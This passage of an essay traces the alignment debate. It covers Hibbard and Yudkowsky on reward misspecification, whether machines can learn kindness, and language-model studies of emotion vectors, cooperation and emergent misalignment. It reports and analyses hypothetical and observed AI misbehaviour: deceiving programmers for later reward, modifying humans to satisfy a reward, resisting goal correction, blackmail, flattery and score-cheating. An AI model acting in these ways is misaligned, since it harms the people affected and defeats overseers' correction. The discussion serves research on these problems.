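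The tank story may not be true, and Yudkowsky acknowledges in a note to *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* that he could not find a first-hand report of it. In his reply to that chapter, Colin Allen remembered hearing the story more than 25 years earlier and thought that repeating it "hardly enlightens". The story clearly illustrates how such a failure would work but gives no evidence of how common such failures are.

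In *Re: Two draft papers*, sent on 5 June, Hibbard (2006) objected that he had never proposed using networks like the Army's, that Yudkowsky had assumed a poor implementation of his idea, and that the 2004 paper had replaced the 2001 plan anyway. He argued that by the time people could build a superintelligence, they could also build recognisers more accurate than any human, and that these would "certainly not be fooled" by tiny smiley faces.

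The next day Yudkowsky explained why he had singled out Hibbard when many AI researchers had made similar mistakes. The book's editors wanted him to quote particular people, and Hibbard had published the idea in what Yudkowsky called a peer-reviewed AI journal, although it was a column in a computer graphics publication. Yudkowsky said that the problem affected supervised learning in general, where a program learns from examples that people have labelled, and that a network the size of a galaxy would have made the same mistake about the tanks. He added that the machine would not notice and correct the error, because the AI "*is* the code" and nobody hands it that code to check.

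On 7 June Hibbard asked Yudkowsky whether he was predicting a failure of intelligence or a failure of friendliness. Hibbard argued that the Army's network had failed to be intelligent, whereas the smiley-face machine was supposed to be brilliant in general but absurdly stupid in the one part that recognised people. He now repudiated the fixed recogniser and asked Yudkowsky to criticise a stronger design, in which the machine recognises humans and their emotions as accurately as any human does, keeps relearning how to do so, and models what makes each person happy in the long term. Yudkowsky compared these refinements to rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic.

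Yudkowsky's fullest answer, in the same message of 12 June, was that he meant a failure of friendliness. A superintelligence could easily tell a smiley face from a smiling person, and so could an ordinary network, since the two images contain different pixels. But the machine must also sort images into those that count as a smile and those that don't, and nothing in an image determines which group it belongs to. He imagined researchers who wanted to detect cloudy days and trained a slightly different network on the same photographs. To their dismay, it learned to detect tanks, and each network would look stupid only to people who had wanted the other result.

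Hibbard answered on 15 June that humans constantly rely on agreeing about how to classify things, and do so well enough to know what others mean. He argued that if a machine is rewarded for agreeing with humans when it learns classifications, a sufficiently intelligent one will learn to classify as they do, and no human thinks a molecular smiley face is a human being. In his public response, *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) accused Yudkowsky of making contradictory assumptions for dramatic effect, because the machine in Yudkowsky's scenario was clever enough to control the galaxy but couldn't tell a smiley face from a human one.

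The published chapter kept the quotation from 2001. Yudkowsky added a note that linked to both sides of the argument and briefly described the 2004 design, which he thought had the same fault.

### The objection Yudkowsky made

Hibbard's plan is open to two objections. The first is that love is a human emotion, so expecting a machine to have it is anthropomorphic. The second is that a machine may learn a standard for happiness that fits the examples but measures something other than happiness. The second objection would be just as serious if Hibbard had asked only for a machine that maximises a happiness score, without using the word "love".

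Yudkowsky made the second objection. His first reply in 2003 was about people getting definitions wrong, and the mannequins, the tanks and the smiley faces are all examples of a measure that fits the wrong things. He never accused Hibbard in these messages of expecting a machine to develop love by itself.

The first objection would have been weak anyway, because Hibbard defined emotions by their role in learning and expected machines to love people only because engineers would build the reward in. He wrote in his 2001 column that intelligent machines "will not have human natures but rather the natures we give them". He wanted them to have no ego or interests of their own, which is close to Yudkowsky's view that designers should leave selfishness out. Other parts of the column are more open to the charge of anthropomorphism, such as the hope that machines designed to be selfless and compassionate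 would be "naturally happy", which Hibbard took from the Dalai Lama's advice to humans.

Michael Prinzing, of the University of North Carolina, later proposed instructing an AI to love humanity because it could satisfy most other final goals in perverse ways. He thus offered love as a remedy for the kind of failure Yudkowsky saw in Hibbard's plan.

Yudkowsky directed the charge of anthropomorphism at Hibbard's defence of the plan. On 12 June 2006 he accused Hibbard of putting himself in the machine's shoes and using his own brain to predict what it would do. *Magical Categories* (Yudkowsky, 2008), a blog essay, turned this criticism into two "anthropomorphic errors".

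One error is to underestimate the complexity of a concept that people developed because of what they value. The boundary of such a concept depends on many values at once, and sometimes on moral reasoning that nobody does until a new case comes up. Yudkowsky gave the example of Terri Schiavo, an American woman whose life support became the subject of a bitter legal dispute. Pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece could not teach a machine whether switching off her life support was murder, because nobody in ancient Greece was on life support.

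The other error is to expect a superintelligence to reject any classification that looks foolish to a human. Hibbard wanted the concept of a smile to describe good behaviour by machines. Counting molecular faces as smiles would serve that purpose terribly, so the mistake seemed to him to be part of the concept itself, where any clever mind would see it. Yudkowsky remarked that someone sorting works of art might say that the Mona Lisa is obviously smiling, although she is only paint.

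The mistake here is to expect a machine to draw the boundaries of a concept where humans would. It differs from the anthropomorphism Yudkowsky attacked in 2001, which was to expect a machine to have human emotions.

### Whether a clever machine would be fooled

In making his accusation of contradiction, Hibbard assumes that the machine uses the same ability to understand the world and to supply its reward. The 2001 design separates the two. Engineers first train the recogniser that supplies the reward in simple machines, then build it unchanged into a more intelligent one.

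Let h be the number of happy people in some possible future, and r the score that the recogniser gives to that future. In all the training examples, r and h rise and fall together. The machine chooses the action with the highest expected r. It may predict h accurately, even in futures where a high r doesn't come with a high h, but this doesn't make it prefer a high h. Suppose that the recogniser also accepts faces that weigh a millionth of a gram. The matter in one 70-kilogram person would make 70 billion of them. A stupid machine would never discover that it could raise r this way, so greater intelligence makes the failure more likely.

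Yudkowsky is therefore right that the two assumptions are consistent, but this doesn't show that the recogniser would accept the tiny faces. *Magical Categories* supports that possibility by counting the ways to classify images. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images and 2^(2^65,536) ways to divide them into smiles and everything else. With only four pixels, there are 16 possible images and 2^16, or 65,536, ways to sort them into two groups. If a teacher labels ten of the 16, six remain unlabelled, and 2^6 = 64 ways of sorting the full set still fit the teacher's labels.

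The count proves that examples alone cannot determine which concept a program learns. But a learning program also has built-in preferences among the remaining possibilities, which researchers call its inductive bias, and Yudkowsky accepted that these determine what it learns. If its preferences are close enough to human ones, it will rule out the tiny faces without explicit instruction. Hibbard expected any intelligent machine to do this, while Yudkowsky thought designers would have to make it happen. Neither had a way to measure how close a given program's preferences would be to human ones.

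The 2004 design is harder to judge. It rewards the recogniser for agreeing with people, so if people are shown a molecular face, they will say it isn't happy and the recogniser will learn from their answer. Yudkowsky replied that a weak machine cannot make such faces, so it would never receive the correction, and that by the time a strong one made them, people's frowns would count for little against the vast number of faces. Requiring the machine to ask people about every new kind of case before acting on it would at least reduce this danger, but Hibbard did not include such a rule. His design also takes agreement from whoever the machine currently recognises as human, so if it ever counted the tiny faces as humans, they could outvote everyone else.

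Yudkowsky suggested that this machine would mistake tiny molecular speakers that chirped "Yes! Good job!" for people who agreed with it. But agreement doesn't itself reward the machine's actions, so the machine would have to use the false agreement to change what counts as happiness, and then produce whatever easily met the new definition. *Magical Categories* describes this longer route, in which the machine mass-produces things resembling programmers who say that hydrogen atoms are happy, because hydrogen atoms are easy to make.

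The essay also supposes that Hibbard succeeds completely, so that the machine recognises as smiles exactly the expressions he would. Yudkowsky thought that a superintelligence would then wire people's faces into permanent smiles and start copying them. The mistake in this case is to reward smiles when people want happiness. A reader commented under the essay that such a machine might behave well early on mainly to deceive its programmers, since the few smiles it could earn by pleasing them would be trivial compared with those it could make later.

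### The error Hibbard admitted, and later readings

Six years after the emails, Hibbard gave up the plan for another reason. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012), he acknowledged that the AI would maximise its reward by modifying humans to make them easier to satisfy. He described this as one case of a general problem with reinforcement learning that other AI researchers had already pointed out. He still thought the smiley-face argument was wrong, but now called it moot.

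The error Hibbard admitted is in one way worse than the one he denied. A better recogniser would stop a machine from filling the galaxy with smiley faces, but even a perfect one wouldn't stop a machine from altering people until almost anything satisfies them, because the altered people really would be satisfied. Yudkowsky had come close to this objection in 2003 with the euphoria drug. Hibbard replied then that the machine would aim at long-term happiness, which rules out a drug that ruins people's lives but not a permanent change to what they want.

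Forum posts and comments were still linking to *Magical Categories* in 2025, and its readers now also disagree about how language models bear on its argument. Those more sympathetic to Hibbard say that Yudkowsky expected the machine to learn a crude concept, such as "looks like a face", and that modern networks can learn a reasonable approximation of what people want even though nobody can write it down. Yudkowsky's defenders reply that an AI may understand human values only after people have lost control of its training, and that nobody knows how to turn a concept an AI has learned into the goal it pursues. Even some of the more sympathetic readers do not think Hibbard's own design would have worked.

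The defenders also point out that the labels in the training data come from people, who make mistakes. A network that predicts the labels perfectly therefore learns what looks happy to the labellers, and a machine that pursues this has a reason to deceive them.

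## Kindness learned through upbringing or from human examples

Hibbard thought that a machine's simple measures of happiness would grow richer as it learned, and compared this to a baby coming to love its mother. Others have trusted teaching more than anything designers build in beforehand. They suggest that a young machine will grow up to be kind if humans raise it with patience and affection.

A machine could learn kindness from people in two ways. It might respond to good treatment, as a child who feels safe often becomes gentler, or it might imitate what it observes, as a child picks up the local accent. A machine that only responds would learn from how people treat it, while one that imitates could learn just as much from watching people treat each other well or from reading about it. Human upbringing mixes the two so thoroughly that parents rarely need to tell them apart, but a machine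 could have either ability without the other.

### Machines as pupils and children

The film *Terminator 2* (1991) gave the idea a popular form. Its robot picks up slang from the boy it protects, and says that it learns more as it has more contact with humans. Near the end, it tells him that it now knows why people cry but can never cry itself.

One academic version of this idea came from Chris Santos-Lang, who changed his mind after publishing *Ethics for Artificial Intelligences* in 2002 under the name Lang. The paper, which became required reading in a Yale course on machine ethics, explained why some experts feared that machines would take over within ten to twenty years, and discussed how to make machines behave as if they appreciated ethics. In a 2011 note, he wrote that readers' comments had convinced him that pessimism about the morals of learning machines is no more justified than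 pessimism about the morals of our children. He added the comparison to later versions of the paper. On his website, Santos-Lang complains that people misunderstood the paper's constructive part.

The comparison with children is reassuring only if machines learn morals in roughly the way children do. Parents can expect their child to become a reasonably decent adult because billions of earlier children have, but no such record exists for machines.

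Wallach (2007), in *Implementing moral decision making faculties in computers and robots*, treated moral education as one of several engineering options. He contrasted "top-down" designs, which apply an ethical theory or a set of laws, with "bottom-up" designs, in which a system explores, learns, and receives rewards for good behaviour. For the latter, he suggested borrowing from Jean Piaget and Lawrence Kohlberg, psychologists who described how children's moral reasoning develops in stages. Designers might need to educate only one machine and could then copy its software. But Wallach thought such learning would be slow, did not know how to define its goal usefully, and left open whether it would work.

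The philosopher Peter Railton made a similar proposal. According to the review essay *Social and Political Aspects of the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he argued that developers should build up an AI's moral reasoning the way children learn morality.

Regina Rini, in *Raising good robots* (2017), compared intelligent machines to teenagers. Like Railton, she is a philosopher, but she did not expect the machines to end up sharing their teachers' morals. She arrived at the comparison after rejecting two alternatives. The first was to let machines discover a universal morality that humans have failed to grasp. She argued that people couldn't tell whether such a machine was becoming better or worse than they were, and would switch it off long before it succeeded. The second was to train machines to share human morality completely. Rini thought that a machine able to reflect would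 one day ask why it had these values, and would suffer when it found out that it had them because they were useful and safe for humans.

She therefore wanted people to act as parents do. Machines would start with many human norms, "because we will not allow anything else", and then gradually develop their own. People should argue with the machines, but allow even choices that no human would find acceptable, as long as the machines can give intelligible reasons. People should use force only against obvious and immediate harm. This rule is risky if the machine is much cleverer than its parents, because a machine with bad goals could also give intelligible reasons and avoid obvious harm until it was too late to intervene.

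Rini anticipated the charge of anthropomorphism. She replied that useful robots will have to think as people do, so they will understand concepts such as resentment and oppression. She also wrote that anthropomorphism is "the reasonable expectation" for an intelligence that people have shaped in their own image. The first part of this reply is weak because understanding resentment is different from feeling it. Yudkowsky's young AI could learn everything about retaliation without acquiring any urge to retaliate. The second part is stronger if shaping a machine in the human image gives it human reactions, which depends on how people shape it.

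In *A Very Human Answer to One of AI's Deepest Dilemmas*, a column for the Association for Psychological Science, the developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik pointed out that humans have always had an alignment problem. Every generation has to create intelligent, independent beings who share its values but can also revise them. Caregivers manage this by passing on earlier generations' values while giving children a protected place to experiment. Gopnik distinguished such care from the bargains that most theories of cooperation describe. A father looking after a helpless infant extends his own interests to include the child's, rather than trading with it.

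She suggested that studying how caregivers succeed might help with aligning machines, and that people would have to care for any truly autonomous ones. But she credited the success of human care to sophisticated abilities in both caregivers and children, such as working out what someone else is thinking. A machine raised by a human caregiver would therefore need the child's abilities.

### The lever and the machinery

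Yudkowsky's reply to upbringing proposals centred on the half they leave out. *Detached Lever Fallacy*, a 2008 blog essay collected on Read the Sequences, takes its title from an old science-fiction programme that he had heard about but never seen. The heroes capture an alien ship that can pass through solid asteroids. Their captain finds a lever on the bridge, decides it must control this ability, pulls it off and takes it home. His own ship can then pass through asteroids too.

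Yudkowsky thought that parents' kindness affects a human child by setting off machinery in the brain that natural selection took millions of years to build. People overlook this machinery because it is hidden and every child has it. The parents' behaviour is visible and differs between families, so it looks like the whole cause. Yudkowsky made the same criticism of early AI programs that stored facts such as "apple is a fruit". The word "apple" calls up a great deal in a human reader's brain, but nothing in a program that lacks the brain's machinery for seeing, holding and tasting apples.

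His case against upbringing runs as follows:

1. A child responds to kindness by becoming kind because it has inherited the means to do so.
2. Responding in a certain way only under certain conditions takes more machinery than responding that way always.
3. A machine has the means to respond to kindness only if programmers deliberately provide it.
4. Programmers who could do that could more easily make the machine kind regardless of its upbringing.

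For the second step he borrowed an example from biology. An animal that grows a thick coat only in cold weather needs the genes for the coat and a way to sense the cold and grow the coat in response. Someone who watches the coat appear may conclude that the cold produced it and that genes played no part.

Human children also do more than copy what surrounds them. Yudkowsky gave the example of creole languages, which arise when children who grow up hearing a jumble of half-formed languages come to speak a full one, with a grammar that nobody taught them. He thought that children raised among aliens would likewise develop a culture much more human than the one they grew up in.

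He also did not think anyone should want to reproduce the human mechanism. Children misbehave partly to find out where the limits are. A machine built to do the same would be dangerous, and it could simply ask instead. Wallach had noticed a similar problem with discipline the year before. He wrote that punishing a robot makes little sense unless its designers have built it to care about the punishment.

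Good parenting won't replace a different goal that the machine already has. Yudkowsky wrote that an AI whose only aim is to maximise the number of paperclips will still have that aim after a loving childhood. It might learn to be polite, because people would then give it more metal.

### How much a learner needs to start with

The first premise is well supported for humans, but Yudkowsky's examples don't all support it equally. He invited readers to try raising a fish as a Mormon or sending a lizard to college. These attempts would fail, which shows that absorbing human culture takes some inherited machinery, but not that it takes human emotions, since fish and lizards also can't learn a language or follow an argument. A machine might have these abilities without the emotions. His claim that Soviet indoctrination failed to produce selfless workers is harder to assess, because Soviet workers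 had many other reasons to perform poorly.

His second premise is sound for animal coats but not for learning in general. Let n be the amount of design work it takes to specify kind behaviour, and s the work of detecting kind parents. If designers have to specify both, the conditional version costs

n + s,

which is more than n. But a machine that copies patterns from its surroundings doesn't need its designers to specify the pattern. They only have to supply the copying mechanism. If this costs c, learning is the cheaper route whenever

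c < n.

A camera works this way. It contains no portraits, but it can photograph anyone in front of it, and building one is much easier than painting everybody in advance. Human kindness is so complicated that n may be enormous, and nobody has managed to write it down. A general method of copying could therefore be possible long before a direct specification is. This also undermines the last step of Yudkowsky's argument, that anyone who could build the conditional response could more easily build the unconditional one.

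A copying mechanism will copy bad examples as well as good ones. Rini described Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016 to learn the speech of young Americans by talking to them. Internet trolls talked to it too, and within hours Tay was praising photographs of Hitler, and Microsoft shut it down. Tay was a simple system, and nobody would say that it had adopted an ideology, but it learned its bad behavior from human examples, and no programmer had written that behavior in.

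The third premise was already doubtful in 2008. Yudkowsky asked whether programmers would really write, line by line, the code that makes an AI hate them when it feels that it has low status, and he assumed they would not. That rules out the idea that someone will add sullen adolescence on purpose, but a program that learns can acquire behaviour that nobody coded.

Yudkowsky accepted that an AI has to learn some things from its surroundings. He insisted that the hard part is designing how it responds to them so that it turns out as intended, and that calling this "learning" makes it sound too easy. The objections to his premises do not undermine this claim. Copying an outward act is easier than copying the motive behind it, and building a mechanism that reliably picks out the motive might be as hard as specifying kindness directly.

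### Reading without absorbing

In *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), Yudkowsky wanted readers to imagine a young AI as "a blank slate" and "a vast silence space". In his 2008 essay on levers, he called the blank slate a chimera. The two remarks are compatible, because the first meant that the AI has no human instincts and the second that a computer without the right program is not ready to learn. Together they describe a machine that can learn but starts without human reactions. This raises the question of what will happen when such a machine reads what humans have written.

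Yudkowsky expected a seed AI to have read much of the Internet. He imagined that after its first punch in the nose, it would consider what it remembered from Usenet discussions, newspapers, fiction and books on evolutionary psychology, and might conclude that punching back was best.

In this picture, the AI consults text for information, as an anthropologist consults field notes, without changing its goals. The only exception he allowed was in a footnote about a fairly stupid AI that retrieves "punch back" from literature, and he expected such an AI to have almost no sense of context. He assumed that a machine would either understand human reactions, and so have no need to copy them, or copy them blindly.

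Language models do something that fits neither description. These systems, which include ChatGPT and Claude, learn by predicting text. The training program shows the model a passage and asks it for the probability of each possible next word (or, more precisely, of each next fragment of a word). If the model gave probability p to the word that actually follows, its error is

−ln p.

The program then changes the numbers inside the model slightly so that the error would have been smaller, and repeats this over a vast amount of text. Suppose a story reads "He punched me in the nose, so I", and the next word is "punched". If the model gives this word a 5 per cent chance, the error is about 3.0; at 50 per cent, it is about 0.7.

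A model can make some progress by learning which words often occur together. To do better, it has to take account of who is speaking, what has just happened to them, and how people react to such things. A character who is afraid of an attacker will run, and one who is joking will laugh. Any internal structure that tracks this will reduce the error, so training tends to strengthen it. The program has no information about retaliation as such, and the developers need not have thought about it.

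Developers then train the model further to answer questions as a helpful assistant. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Anthropic, which develops Claude, compares this assistant to a character in a novel and the model to the novel's author. Developers can't specify what the assistant should do in every situation, so the model fills the gaps with what it learned about people from the original text. The paper concludes that an assistant might show emotional behaviour even if nobody meant to train it to.

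### Emotion concepts in Claude

They tested this on Claude Sonnet 4.5. They chose 171 emotion words, such as "calm" and "desperate", and had the model write 1,200 short stories for each word about a character who feels that emotion. They then recorded the model's internal activity, as long lists of numbers, while it processed the stories. For each emotion, they averaged the activity over its stories, subtracted the average for all the emotions, and removed patterns common in neutral text. They called the result an emotion vector.

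The emotion vectors responded to more than emotional words. The researchers gave the model a sentence about taking a painkiller for back pain and changed only the number of milligrams, from a safe dose to a dangerous one. The vectors' activity changed with the dose. This reaction requires understanding what the number means, so the machinery seems to have the sense of context that Yudkowsky expected a copying machine to lack.

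In the most informative experiment, the researchers wrote descriptions of 64 activities, paired each with every other in both orders, and asked the model which of the two it would prefer, for a total of 4,032 questions. They converted the answers into Elo scores, which are used to rank chess players based on whom they beat. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2,465, formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people of their savings scored 583. Activities whose descriptions activated the "blissful" vector tended to score high (a correlation of 0.71), while those that activated the "hostile" vector tended to score low (−0.74).

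This correlation might mean only that pleasant activities have pleasant descriptions. To test whether the vectors affected the choices, the researchers added them while the model was processing half of the activities and left the other half alone. Adding "blissful" raised an activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that would otherwise win half of its contests would win about 77 per cent after a gain of 212 and about 15 per cent after a loss of 303. Across the 35 vectors tested, those with stronger correlations in the first experiment also had larger effects in the second.

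Sofroniew and colleagues also reported that the vectors influence how often the model resorts to blackmail, flatters users, or cheats to get a high score on a task. They use the term "functional emotions" for behaviour that resembles that of a person influenced by an emotion and depends on these internal concepts. They stress that this does not imply the model feels anything.

Their study has important limits. It examined a single model, whose own stories supplied the vectors, and the researchers think some quirks of those stories probably remain in the vectors. The model gave its preferences by answering questions, so its choices had no consequences. Adding the "blissful" vector to the words that describe an activity may also make the option sound better without changing what the model is inclined to pursue. The blackmail finding is less open to this doubt because the vectors affected the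 model's conduct in a scenario rather than its comparison of phrases.

### Cooperation in repeated games

People can also test whether a machine has learned kindness by watching how it treats others when it would gain by betraying them. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) entered language models in tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The scoring was the same as in the earlier example of bargaining with a machine, with 3 points each for cooperating, 1 each for betraying each other, and 5 for a lone betrayer. The opponents included ten standard strategies such as Tit for Tat. After each of five phases, high-scoring strategies gained copies in a population of 24 and low-scoring ones lost them.

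The researchers varied the chance that a match would end after each round, and told the models what it was. If this chance is e, steady cooperation with a partner who never forgives a betrayal is worth

3 / e

on average, and betraying that partner from the start is worth

5 + (1 − e) / e.

Cooperation is therefore the better choice as long as e is below one half. The table compares these values with how often two of the models cooperated against the whole field. (The values ignore the rule that ended every match after 30 rounds.)

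| Chance of ending after each round | Value of cooperation | Value of betrayal | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated | GPT-4o mini cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 14 | 85.2% | 87.6% |
| 25% | 12 | 8 | 76.8% | 87.1% |
| 75% | 4 | 5.3 | 2.2% | 95.7% |

Google's Gemini behaved much like the bargaining agent that Yudkowsky described in 2001, cooperating when future rounds were likely and hardly ever otherwise. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini cooperated even more when future rounds were unlikely. In the harshest tournament, it had died out by the third phase, while Gemini grew from two copies to sixteen. In a separate tournament with three language models, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku cooperated 95.8 per cent of the time, and Payne and Alloui-Cros found it the most willing to resume cooperation after either it or its opponent had defected.

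GPT-4o mini went on cooperating after the advantage had gone, but this is weak evidence of loyalty. When three matches in four end after the first round, about three-quarters of all moves are opening moves, made before the other player has done anything to be grateful for. The prompt also told the models to maximise their total score. A model that cooperates 95.7 per cent of the time under those conditions is either following a habit that overrides its instructions or failing to work out what they require, and we can't tell which from the figures.

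The gap between the two companies' models is more informative. Both had learned from large amounts of human writing, and they received identical prompts. If reading about humans were enough to instil a particular attitude to cooperation, their results should not have been as far apart as 2.2 and 95.7 per cent. Differences in the text, in later training or in reasoning ability must have mattered a great deal. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each of these conditions only once, with small models that were soon out of date, so the exact percentages deserve little weight, but a difference of more than 90 points is harder to dismiss.

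### Bad lessons that spread

Parents worry that a child who falls into bad company will pick up more than one bad habit, and something similar happens in language models. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained a model to write code with hidden security flaws, and it also began to give hostile answers to questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly much more widely.

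The spread is uneven, and Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) later studied why in their paper *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* They could partly predict which questions would get bad answers after the narrow training from the model's internal activity on those questions beforehand, even using activity from before the model was trained to be an assistant. The narrow training's effects on the model's activity overlapped considerably between the training examples and unrelated questions. They also varied the pace of training, hoping to teach the narrow task equally well with less general damage, but found no clearly better result.

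These findings support advocates of upbringing, because what a machine learns from examples can change its conduct far beyond the situations in the examples. But they also fit Yudkowsky's picture of a lever connected to hidden machinery. A little training in writing bad code has broad effects because of structure the model already had. A human child gets such structure from evolution, while a language model gets it from earlier training on text.

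Kindness taught to a machine can also be fragile. Developers train their assistants at length to be helpful and harmless, but a little further training on bad examples, such as careless code, can undo part of this. People change too, but a few weeks of writing careless code does not usually make a well-brought-up programmer hostile to humanity.

### A kind character and a kind author

None of these experiments directly shows whether language models have humanlike motives or only produce humanlike output. The difference matters because a motive should keep guiding behaviour when the setting changes, while output that only seems humanlike may stop.

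"Only output" is too weak a description of Claude, because its internal emotion vectors respond to meaning and changing them changes what the model does. *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, Anthropic's own summary of the research, says that modern training pushes models to act like characters with human traits, and that it may then be natural for them to develop machinery that emulates parts of human psychology.

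But "humanlike motives" is too strong a description. A person who is angry in the morning may still be angry at lunch, even if the conversation has changed. Sofroniew and colleagues found no sign of such a lasting emotional state in the assistant. The vectors represent whichever emotion is relevant at a given point in the text, including the emotions of the user or a character in a story. The model can use earlier text to track how the assistant was supposed to feel, but this is more like consulting a script than staying in a mood. A commentary from Stanford's Luo Lab questions whether such computations can teach us much about those in biological brains, but suggests that a kind of psychiatric monitoring could be useful for language models.

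A novelist who writes a convincing murderer has to understand what drives murderers but doesn't have to want anyone dead. If a language model is like this novelist, its kindness as an assistant is evidence that it can write kind characters, but not much evidence of how it would act with more freedom. Yudkowsky and Soares's later account of training supports this argument, since rewarding a machine for humanlike text might leave it with motives nothing like human ones.

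A novelist, however, has a life outside the book, with a family, debts and opinions. Nobody has shown that today's language models have anything comparable behind the characters they produce. If they don't, the character's dispositions may be the only ones the system has, and raising a kind machine would mostly mean training the character well. Otherwise, the character could be a poor guide to the whole system. Researchers can investigate this, for example by checking whether a model pursues the same ends under many different characters, but good behaviour by the assistant character alone wouldn't settle the question.

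The distinction matters less for harm than for kindness. A system that plays a resentful character while it controls a company's email can do what a resentful employee would do, whether or not there is any resentment behind the role. One lapse of this sort may be enough. Kindness has to hold in every situation where a great deal is at stake. Suppose that a kind character holds up in 999 out of 1,000 such situations, and that each is independent of the others. The chance that it gets through 1,000 of them without a single failure is

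0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

In reality the failures would probably not be independent, since the same unusual circumstances could affect thousands of copies of a model at once.

Training on human text also revives the idea that machines might respond to good treatment. Human writing is full of people who return kindness for kindness and insult for insult, so a model that has learned these patterns may have acquired some of the machinery that Yudkowsky's lever lacked. Polite users might then get a more cooperative character. Kind treatment can affect a conversation in this way, but an upbringing would have to change the model lastingly. Talking to a finished model does not normally do that unless developers use the conversation for further training.

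### A source besides evolution and design

In 2001, Yudkowsky argued that any complex functional adaptation must come from either natural selection or a deliberate designer. The emotion concepts in Claude fit neither source well. They are complex in roughly his sense, because they consist of internal structure that responds to many different situations and influences behaviour in suitable ways. But they did not evolve in a population of ancestors, and nobody at Anthropic set out to design them. They arose because they helped to predict the writing of beings who had emotions.

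Yudkowsky's defenders can reply that evolution is still the ultimate source of these patterns, since it produced the humans who wrote the text. That is true and explains why the patterns are human, but it doesn't support his conclusion. He inferred that an engineered AI lacks human reactions because it has no ancestors that went through the relevant evolutionary pressures. If a machine can acquire those reactions by learning from humans, its lack of such ancestors isn't enough to show that it lacks the reactions.

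A language model's acquired version of a human emotion may also differ from the original in ways that are hard to see. Human anger evolved because it served the angry person. The corresponding structure in a language model survived training because it improved predictions, and later training may have put it to other uses. It can reproduce the typical signs and effects of anger without the limits that other human instincts place on it, or without the persistence that makes a grudge dangerous. We cannot work out which parts of anger a model has acquired from the purpose anger served in humans.

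A model trained on human writing is most likely to pick up the traits for which the 2001 argument was strongest, such as vengefulness, jealousy and wounded pride, because people tell stories and argue about them constantly. Loyalty, remorse and tenderness are also common in human writing, but training a model to predict the next word does not favor them over the harmful traits.

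## From the diagnosis to the deliberate design of goals

If nobody has put human motives into a machine, it will lack kindness for the same reason it lacks malice. Yudkowsky concluded that designers who want a benevolent machine have to build benevolence into it deliberately. He thus went from criticising other people's proposals to making one of his own.

### The missing premise

The diagnosis alone doesn't show that an AI's goals need to be deliberately designed. Lifts and chess programs have no kindness either, and people live safely with them. The argument that a powerful machine without built-in benevolence would be dangerous needs at least two more claims. One is that a machine will not become good merely by becoming intelligent. The other is that few of the goals it might have are good for humans when pursued with great power.

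In 2001 Yudkowsky defended neither claim at length. He gave examples, such as the traffic-control AI that runs over pedestrians, but a few examples cannot show how common such goals are. He was still unsure whether a superintelligence might find the right morality by itself. He relied instead on engineering caution. Someone forecasting the income from a toll bridge should assume half as many drivers as expected, he wrote, but the engineer should assume ten times as many, most of them in fifteen-ton trucks.

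Yudkowsky also compared the stakes. An AI that runs a city's traffic affects a few million people, while a superintelligence affects everyone, which in 2001 meant about six billion people. On a strict count of lives, a 0.1 per cent chance of superintelligence therefore matters about as much as the certainty of the traffic AI, since 0.1 per cent of six billion is six million. Yudkowsky did not accept such arithmetic strictly, but he thought it showed that designers should prepare for the more powerful machine. This is a good reason to build in benevolence even if most goals turn out to be harmless, but it does not show that most goals are harmful.

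Bostrom supplied the first claim in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), which also set out instrumental convergence. His orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. He used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and such skill can serve one end as well as another. A later paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics 1*, defends the thesis for machines that people could build. It argues that if humans can build a human-level AI, they can build one with any of an extremely broad range of goals, and that the same holds for superintelligent agents. A machine's high intelligence is therefore no reason to presume that it is moral.

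The thesis contradicts Yudkowsky's teenage belief that superintelligence must bring "supermorality". But it concerns only what is possible, so it allows for both a kind superintelligence and an indifferent one.

Yudkowsky argued for the second claim in "Value is Fragile", a 2009 blog essay. He thought that human values have many parts, and that leaving out even one could ruin the result. A machine that shared every human value except the dislike of boredom might find the single best experience and repeat it forever. If a goal so close to the human one can fail this badly, a goal chosen without regard for humans will probably do worse. Instrumental convergence adds a reason to expect active harm, since a machine with almost any large-scale goal has a use for the matter and energy that people depend on.

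These arguments fill most of the gap, but they don't establish how likely a bad goal is, because nobody picks a machine's goals at random. Language models have also acquired human patterns that no designer put there. The evidence supports the advice not to assume a machine is benevolent without checking, but it gives less support to the stronger claim that only deliberate design can make a machine benevolent.

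### Content, acquisition and structure

People often describe Friendly AI as a plan to write down human values and install them in a machine. *Creating Friendly AI* proposed nothing of the kind. Yudkowsky rejected "endless lists of proscriptions for hapless AIs to follow", and divided the work into three problems:

- Friendship content is the problem of building an AI that makes a particular decision correctly.
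- Friendship acquisition is the problem of building one that can learn what Friendliness is.
- Friendship structure is the problem of building one that wants to learn it.

One of his examples shows how they differ. A programmer tells a powerful AI, "Love thy mommy and daddy." The AI decides to turn the universe into copies of the programmer, which is an error of content. The programmer protests that this is not what he meant by love. The AI needs the ability to acquire Friendliness to work out from the protest what he did mean. But the AI in this version lacks structure, so it doesn't care what he meant. It carries on because changing its goal would lead to fewer copies.

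Yudkowsky then imagined a series of repairs. The next AI takes its real goal to be the programmer's satisfaction with its goals, so it gives up the copies and decides to rewire his brain for maximum satisfaction, much like the machine in the error Hibbard admitted in 2012. A more sophisticated AI treats the programmer's words as evidence about the right goal and assumes that his later statements are better informed. It accepts the correction immediately, but it has already converted the Midwest. The last AI remembers having been wrong about its goals before. It weighs a ten-second delay against the chance of obliterating the Midwest by mistake, and asks before acting.

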